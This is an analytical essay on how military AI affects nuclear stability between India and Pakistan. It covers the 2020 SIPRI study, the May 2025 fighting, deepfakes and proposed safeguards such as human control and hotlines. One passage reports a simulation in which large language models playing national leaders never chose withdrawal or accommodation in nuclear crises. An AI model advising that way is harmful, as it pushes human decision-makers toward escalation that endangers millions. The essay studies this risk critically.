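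Sial applies the idea to India, whose doctrine she believes has shifted towards counterforce and pre-emption. She lists India's missile defences, its $5.2 billion order for Russian S-400 air defence systems, its 2019 anti-satellite weapon test, and its BrahMos cruise missiles on Su-30 aircraft. Combined with better surveillance and automatic target recognition, these capabilities could persuade Pakistan that it must act early or lose its deterrent.

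Few of the items on her list are AI, however, and some are weaker evidence than she claims. She treats India's launch of 104 satellites on one rocket as proof that it could put several warheads on one missile, but releasing satellites is easier than steering warheads to separate targets through the atmosphere. This objection doesn't affect her strongest point, which is that states keep the role of AI in their nuclear forces secret, so Pakistan may react to what it believes India has.

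Kulshrestha expects swarms of small drones carrying highly energetic nanomaterial explosives to do as much damage as a primitive atomic bomb, without the radiation, and perhaps to replace tactical nuclear weapons. The figures he cites for these explosives vary widely, from about twice the power of present ones to the same power at a hundredth of the weight. Even on the second figure, matching the Hiroshima bomb, which released the energy of roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, would take about 150 tonnes of explosive. Precision could make up for some of that, since a swarm could disable an air base without flattening a city. A swarm that could destroy missile launchers would affect nuclear stability even if it were far less powerful than an atomic bomb.

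### Uses that could reduce the risk

The same contributors also saw benefits in AI. Topychkanov thought that applying it to satellite images could help China, India and Pakistan interpret each other's movements correctly, perhaps under an agreement on shared aerial monitoring. Sial said AI could improve early warning and detect intruders in command networks. She had also seen the Strategic Plans Division use fingerprint, retina and face recognition to control access to its buildings. Kritika Roy, an Indian analyst, suggested that AI could help monitor nuclear developments and verify agreements.

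Access control and network defence are the safest of these, because they protect one side's weapons without exposing the other's. Image-analysis software that confirms a missile launcher is in its garrison reassures an analyst who fears an attack, but it also gives a military planner the launcher's location.

### Military AI in the two countries since 2020

Topychkanov described India's progress in 2020 as modest and Pakistan's as even less visible. Roy and Kulshrestha described the work of India's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, a state laboratory, but Topychkanov noted that neither named a product of the laboratory directly linked to nuclear forces. Roy expected this to continue for many years. India's procurement was slow and risk-averse, and she thought mission-critical systems would probably need "another revolution in AI".

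Topychkanov acknowledged that the evidence on Pakistan was indirect. Sial cited a "fully automated" Strategic Command and Control Support System, but her source describes a system that keeps leaders informed at all times of where their strategic weapons are and what state they are in. The description does not suggest that it can launch them. Topychkanov concluded that outsiders could not establish who had built the system or how much AI it used.

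Conventional forces have since adopted AI faster than many expected. *South Asia's Nuclear Dilemma in the Age of the Intelligent Bomb* (The Diplomat, 2023) estimated that India was five to ten years from adopting advanced military AI. In *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, Khan (2026) describes an Indian force that already connects automated air defences, counter-drone systems and AI-assisted intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Pakistan's air force has set up AI research centres. In February 2026 it completed Golden Eagle, an exercise in which crewed aircraft operated with strike drones and loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area before diving on a target).

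Roy was right about India's procurement system but less accurate about its effects. A Carnegie Endowment analysis from October 2025 still calls the regular process cumbersome, but says emergency purchases have become the preferred way around it. Her forecast for nuclear systems has been more accurate. Khan writes that AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems in South Asia and that neither India nor Pakistan has signalled support for autonomous nuclear decisions.

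In *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, the Indian analysts Patil and Rawat (2025) propose limiting AI to "suggestion, not action" in nuclear matters. They would allow much more autonomy in conventional war, where hesitation can lose a battle. This distinction is hard to maintain because, as they also warn, nuclear and conventional systems have become entangled, so an autonomous conventional attack might hit nuclear systems.

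AI that only advises leaders could still push them towards escalation. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) describe a simulation in which three large language models played national leaders in nuclear crises. Under acute pressure, none ever chose to withdraw or accommodate the other side. The 2020 contributors had not considered such advisers. However, this was a simulation, and neither India nor Pakistan is known to use such a model in nuclear planning.

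### The fighting of May 2025

Topychkanov returned to his escalation ladder in a talk at a conference in Islamabad, printed in CISS's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2025). He added that an adversary could plant false data for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) systems to collect, and that states were merging their conventional and nuclear command and warning systems. The conference opened, according to CISS, on 22 April 2025, the same day that attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir.

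India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck what it called terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan, and the two sides exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. Akhtar, who gives a Pakistani view, reports almost 70 deaths and calls it the worst fighting in nearly three decades. The military operations hotline helped to end the fighting, as did American diplomacy.

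The conflict matched much of what Topychkanov expected of "hot" warfare. Vasudeva and Sahgal (2025) call it the first drone battle between two nuclear-armed nations. Ladwig (2026) finds that intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), decoys, and drones used against air defences helped India strike accurately from a distance. Drones were important, but India used high-precision weapons for its opening strikes, so "key role" slightly overstates their part.

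AI also played the supporting role he described. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian Army's information systems during the fighting, told reporters that the army had fed AI 26 years of data on Pakistani military movements. According to ThePrint, he said this modelling was 94% accurate when combined with live information. The Jerusalem Post reported that more than 23 Indian applications gave commanders a shared picture of the battlefield.

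It is unclear whether the 94% is the share of real targets that the system found or the share of its reported targets that were real, and the false-alarm example shows how much the two can differ. The figure does not support Nazir and Imtiaz's inference that one strike in 17 may have been wrong, because it concerns locating Pakistani forces, and officers could reject a target before anyone fired. Their underlying worry is sounder, since missile systems can look alike to a sensor and a mistaken strike might hit a dual-capable one. An April 2026 analysis in South Asian Voices adds that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily (automation bias), which could make escalation harder to control.

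Neither of Topychkanov's two nearer risks is known to have happened. Ten months later, Khan still described misread radar signals and drones blamed on the wrong party as possibilities. India is developing an autonomous combat aircraft called Ghatak, but Nazir and Imtiaz do not say it would carry nuclear weapons.

The fighting also did not fit the ladder well. Both sides attacked military installations, which Topychkanov had placed on the fourth step, with full mobilisation and a full nuclear alert. Yet Akhtar says that Pakistan did not even convene its National Command Authority, despite early reports that it would. Pakistan did test a ballistic missile days before the fighting began, which supports Topychkanov's warning that nuclear signals can come early. On 12 May, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". Akhtar concludes that deterrence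 prevented a general war. But if India decides that it can strike military targets without nuclear consequences, the next crisis could begin on a higher step.

False information did more damage than false alarms. Akhtar writes that fabricated content made events harder to verify and raised the risk of misperception. Nazir and Imtiaz mention synthetic audio in which a senior Pakistani commander appeared to declare a nuclear alert. Verbruggen had warned in 2020 that fake images could create public demand for retaliation, and Sial had pointed to manipulated information in the 2019 Kashmir crisis. In the volume's conclusion, Topychkanov had asked who would want to use such means to provoke a war between nuclear-armed states. No one had to want a war for the falsehoods to spread in May 2025, because partisan media and nationalist social media users were enough to spread them.

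After the fighting, Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command to handle its conventional missiles. Akhtar argues that this will separate them more clearly from its nuclear missiles, whereas Topychkanov had described the two merging when he spoke in Islamabad. But an Indian radar operator would still see only a missile in flight and have a few minutes to work out which command had fired it.

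## How did he and his co-authors propose to reduce the risk?

Topychkanov wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, SIPRI's final report of June 2020, with Lora Saalman, Fei Su, Moa Peldán Carlsson and Vincent Boulanin, who led the work. They proposed that nuclear-armed states be more open about military AI, cooperate on making it safe, and keep people in charge of any decision to launch. In his South Asian volume, published two months earlier, Topychkanov had also debated remedies with two Sri Lankan contributors who wanted legally binding rules.

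### The findings of June 2020

The authors collected information on each nuclear-armed state's AI plans. According to SIPRI's summary, they also drew on workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York, where AI experts and arms control specialists discussed how a crisis might escalate. Their results are informed opinion, and they called any assessment at that stage speculative.

Topychkanov and his co-authors found that every nuclear-armed state had made AI a priority, but that governments had published little about its role in their nuclear forces. They expected adoption to be slow and its effects to differ by region. AI could make a state doubt that it could still retaliate against a stronger rival. A weaker state might also use AI to narrow the gap, and evenly matched states might feel better prepared for a crisis. Fear of AI could do harm before the technology existed, because a government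 that expected a rival to use AI to find its missiles one day might start preparing immediately.

The authors found it hard to imagine AI alone causing a state to use nuclear weapons. In one scenario, a state launched a preventive strike because software predicted an enemy attack. A Russian participant doubted that anyone could build such software, because there had been no nuclear attack since 1945 and the software would have to learn from war games. Participants found it more believable that a state would turn to nuclear weapons if AI helped leave it far behind in conventional ones.

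In April, Topychkanov had warned in his own chapter that an autonomous vehicle able to carry nuclear weapons could make a neighbour fear a surprise attack. In June, he and his colleagues were more cautious in their joint report, writing that a misread unmanned vehicle was not currently a credible cause of nuclear escalation in South Asia. India and Pakistan had only begun to acquire armed drones, and their air strikes in February 2019 had reportedly not changed the alert status of their nuclear weapons. The two statements are compatible if the April warning applied only once such vehicles were in service, but he had listed that risk among the more immediate ones.

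The authors worried more about Russia and the United States, which keep nuclear forces on high alert. In a scenario from the workshops, Russian sensors near Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object and Russia raises its naval alert. The United States notices and does the same. The object is a surveillance drone that an American ally has lost control of without telling anyone.

At the launch, Topychkanov said it was important to "not overestimate the danger that AI poses", but added that "we also must not underestimate the risk of doing nothing", according to SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*.

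### What the five authors recommended

They compared three ways to act. A treaty carries the most authority, but negotiations can take decades and end in the weakest terms that everyone will accept. A government can adopt a measure quickly on its own, but it can abandon it just as easily. The authors saw confidence-building measures (CBMs) between states as a useful compromise.

Many of their confidence-building measures concerned transparency. Governments would publish their AI strategies, their advice on testing, and doctrines stating where their armed forces would and would not use AI. Each would name a contact for military AI, because responsibility was usually spread across ministries. Nuclear-armed states would also explain how people controlled AI in early-warning systems, guarantee that no launch decision was fully automated, and announce exercises or seabed surveys that a rival might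 misread. Such an announcement could have stopped the Murmansk scenario at its first step.

Declarations about software are harder to check than notices of exercises. The authors pointed out that an outsider cannot tell whether an air defence system runs on hand-written rules or machine learning. A rival would have to trust the declaration, and the technical detail that would make it convincing might also show how to deceive the system.

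Every nuclear-armed state faced the problem that nobody had a reliable way to test machine-learning systems, so Topychkanov and his co-authors proposed joint work on AI safety. They suggested joint research on testing methods and, as a less likely project, a way for underwater vehicles to tell friend from foe. Unofficial "track 2" talks between experts would come first, followed by talks that included officials and then by formal negotiations. Rivals have a common interest in this work because a false alarm in Pakistan endangers India. But better testing would also make an adversary's weapons more dependable, which limits how much either side would share.

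They also wanted states to explore using AI for arms control, for example to help verify treaties. This would be more useful to states that already have limits to verify than to India and Pakistan, which have no limits on their arsenals.

The last and hardest step was to agree on limits for AI in nuclear forces. Workshop participants generally thought a broad AI treaty premature, but all of them were uncomfortable with fully automated nuclear command. The authors thought states might agree to ban its development under international law without restricting other military uses of AI. Verifying the ban would require inspectors to read the code of a nuclear command system, which no government was likely to allow. The authors therefore suggested that the ban might have no verification, like the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. That precedent is discouraging because the Soviet Union ran a large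 secret weapons programme after joining. Russia would also have to settle whether a person takes the last step in Perimetr.

Other limits could keep autonomous surveillance vehicles out of certain areas, or rule out AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command and the use of deepfakes to influence an adversary.

States could adopt some safeguards without a rival's agreement. Topychkanov and his co-authors advised them to keep early-warning systems separate from launch systems, with people as the only link. They proposed cross-checking data from different types of sensor, and results from algorithms trained on different data, before trained analysts reviewed the outcome. They also warned that human supervision could fail, as it did when American Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They wanted machine learning kept out of nuclear command until there were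 reliable ways to test it.

The authors also supported two older ideas. All nuclear-armed states would promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia and the United States would take theirs off high alert. The authors considered both unlikely, and some Russian and American participants opposed the promise. Lower alert would give officials more time to discover a mistake, whatever software a state used.

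### Would a ban on autonomous weapons work?

Yanitra Kumaraguru, a law lecturer at the University of Colombo, went much further in Topychkanov's volume, calling for a ban on developing, producing and using lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. She argued that a machine has no moral agency and should not decide who dies. It might also fail to distinguish fighters from civilians, for example when a child picks up a gun from the roadside. If it killed unlawfully, a court might be unable to decide whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander was responsible.

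She held that human control required an operator who understood the situation, had time to judge it, and could intervene immediately before the weapon used force. Merely approving a machine's suggestion would not count. She thought states might have to negotiate outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, because its consensus rule let a few governments block progress.

Topychkanov replied that in the history of nuclear arms control, states had never banned or controlled a technology during research and development. They had usually waited until testing, deployment and use showed what they could limit. He also asked how anyone would verify the ban. He accepted that it might begin without verification, as the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had, and suggested that states could later announce deployments of LAWS and confine them to agreed places. But no nuclear-armed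 state has joined that treaty, so it is a poor guide to restraining countries that want the weapons.

Kumaraguru cited the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before armies used them widely, but this precedent answers only part of his objection. The protocol shows that states can act early, but it is not a nuclear agreement, and it bans only the use and transfer of these lasers, not their development or production. It also covers a weapon designed for one recognisable effect. Autonomy is harder to define because a software update could add it to a human-controlled weapon.

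The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a better counterexample because it comes from nuclear arms control itself. It barred the superpowers from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. On the usual reading, it still allowed laboratory research, so Topychkanov's claim holds for research but is too broad for development. He also departed from the claim himself two months later, when he and his SIPRI colleagues suggested that states might prohibit the development of fully automated nuclear command.

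He also wrote that a ban on developing and producing LAWS was not attractive to India or Pakistan. This is doubtful for Pakistan, which had called for a ban as early as 2013 and in 2024 proposed elements of a legal instrument restricting such weapons. A state that expects its rival to have better technology has a reason to want binding limits.

The ban's narrow scope is a bigger weakness if the goal is to reduce nuclear risk. It would keep robots that choose their own targets away from disputed borders, but it would not cover early-warning software that raises a false alarm or a program that advises a leader to escalate.

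### Do confidence-building measures need to be binding?

Malinda Meegoda, a researcher at the Lakshman Kadirgamar Institute in Colombo, supported global restrictions on autonomous weapons but concentrated on confidence-building measures. He wanted these to be legally binding because India and Pakistan could avoid carrying out political promises. His priority was restraint in cyber operations that could cause physical damage. An armed group might use a cyberweapon against a nuclear-armed state, and that state could blame its neighbour.

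Meegoda proposed that China, India and Pakistan set up nuclear risk-reduction centres like those of Russia and the United States, permanent offices through which governments exchange notifications. The American centre added cybersecurity to its work in 2013. He also wanted an agreement modelled on the 1972 Soviet–American accord on incidents at sea, which set rules to prevent collisions. Topychkanov supported both proposals and said that the naval agreement should cover autonomous weapons. The 1972 accord deals with ships and aircraft on and over the high seas, so the agreement would need new rules for the swarms of underwater vehicles that also worried Meegoda.

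India and Pakistan's record gives only limited support to the idea that legal form is what matters. The formal agreements they reached between 1988 and 2007 on nuclear installations, missile tests and accidents have no verification mechanism. Topychkanov noted that neither wanted another country involved in controlling its nuclear arsenal. Pakistan has a clear military reason, because it protects its weapons by hiding and moving them, and an inspector who confirmed their location would make them easier to attack. India would have to consider what China might learn from inspections.

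These agreements can also work partly without inspectors. A country that leaves a nuclear site off the list it sends each January loses the agreement's protection for that site, and radar can often detect an unannounced missile test. A promise not to put certain software in a weapon has no comparable check. CBMs for AI are therefore more likely to last if they cover visible acts, such as sending an unmanned vehicle towards a border, rather than code.

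Topychkanov put dialogue on nuclear doctrine first, along with simple unilateral steps such as disclosing military AI research. He thought India and Pakistan could not agree on the dangers of lethal autonomous weapons until they had discussed them. China, India and Pakistan had already held track 2 talks, and China and India had an annual defence dialogue, but the three avoided the subject of nuclear weapons and emerging technology. His order is sensible, though dialogue faces the same political obstacles as the larger measures, as was clear when India froze dialogue after the Mumbai attack. Meegoda likewise thought his own proposals could collapse at any moment without progress on the border disputes.

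### Pledges of human control since 2020

Governments have made most progress on the principle that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. By SIPRI's count (2025), just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over such decisions. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the pledges behind that count. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made theirs in 2022. Pakistan joined them in endorsing the blueprint from a September 2024 summit on responsible military AI, and that blueprint included the same principle. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the principle for China and the United States.

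The 2022 pledge covers actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which could include assessing a warning as well as ordering a launch. No government has fully specified which actions these are. Some officials from states without nuclear weapons also dislike the principle, because it could seem to legitimise nuclear use as long as a person orders it.

By October 2025, neither Russia nor India had taken a clear official position on the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which does not rule it out in the future. In talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems, Russia has called it inappropriate to discuss forms and degrees of human involvement. India's doctrine allows only a political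 council to authorise nuclear use, and retired Indian officers have argued for human oversight, but neither is an official pledge about AI.

Topychkanov and his co-authors had expected the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, to be the only UN forum suited to constructive talks on the risks of AI in nuclear command. In late 2025 the committee and then the full Assembly voted on a resolution about those risks. Assembly resolutions can help to set norms but are not legally binding, so this one does not oblige Russia, India or Pakistan to change anything.

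In 2020, Topychkanov and his co-authors hoped that future talks between the United States and Russia might include lowering alert levels. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, so those talks would have to begin without agreed limits or inspections to build on.

### What SIPRI changed in 2025

Together, SIPRI's two 2025 reports keep much of the 2020 proposals but change their emphasis. Topychkanov wrote neither report, but Saalman and Su, his co-authors in 2020, helped to write the October one.

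| Proposal in June 2020 | SIPRI's reports in 2025 | Action by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over launch | Kept, with a call to define which actions need a person | Pledges from five of the nine nuclear-armed states |
| Ban on fully automated nuclear command | Revised into a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems | No ban |
| No first use and lower alert | Dropped as recommendations, though launch on warning remains a subject for talks | Not adopted by Russia or the United States |
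| Openness about military AI | Kept, with national declarations on AI in nuclear forces | Partial and uneven |
| Joint research on AI safety | Revised into shared risk assessments and national safety standards | No joint programme reported by October 2025 |
| Several sensors, trained operators | Kept | Mostly secret |
| AI to verify arms control | Broadened to stockpile safety and the detection of illicit nuclear activity | Both already in use in the United States |

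The June paper, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, focused on conventional military AI, which the 2020 authors had treated as one part of a larger problem. Events support this change in focus. Su and colleagues note that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones in 2024 and 2025 to damage Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. A rule limited to nuclear command would not have covered those attacks. Chernavskikh and Palayer were also more tentative about remedies. They wanted researchers to work through specific crisis scenarios first, and then use the findings to inform possible training standards, hotlines and notifications.

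The retreat from lower alert reflects the behaviour of nuclear-armed states. Su and colleagues found that those with launch-on-warning postures seemed to be growing more committed to them. They also cite an argument that India is building a launch-on-warning capability, partly by storing Agni missiles in canisters with their warheads already attached. If so, South Asia is losing a safeguard that the 2020 authors had counted in its favour.

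The October paper's proposed ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems would address Topychkanov's fear of unmanned vehicles that might carry nuclear weapons. Its authors suggested that the ban might have to cover every autonomous platform capable of carrying nuclear or conventional weapons, so that a government could not evade it by calling a nuclear system conventional. This would make agreement harder, because states would have to give up some conventional drones too. The authors believed that no autonomous nuclear system was yet in operation, so they were proposing the kind of early ban that Topychkanov had doubted in April 2020. Russia's progress with Poseidon leaves little time to negotiate a ban.

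They also proposed hotlines for incidents involving AI, and thought these could be particularly useful to India and Pakistan. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at targets that included the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. That was too little time to settle the question by telephone. A hotline would be more useful before a launch, to explain that an unmanned vehicle had strayed across the border, or afterwards, to stop a second strike.
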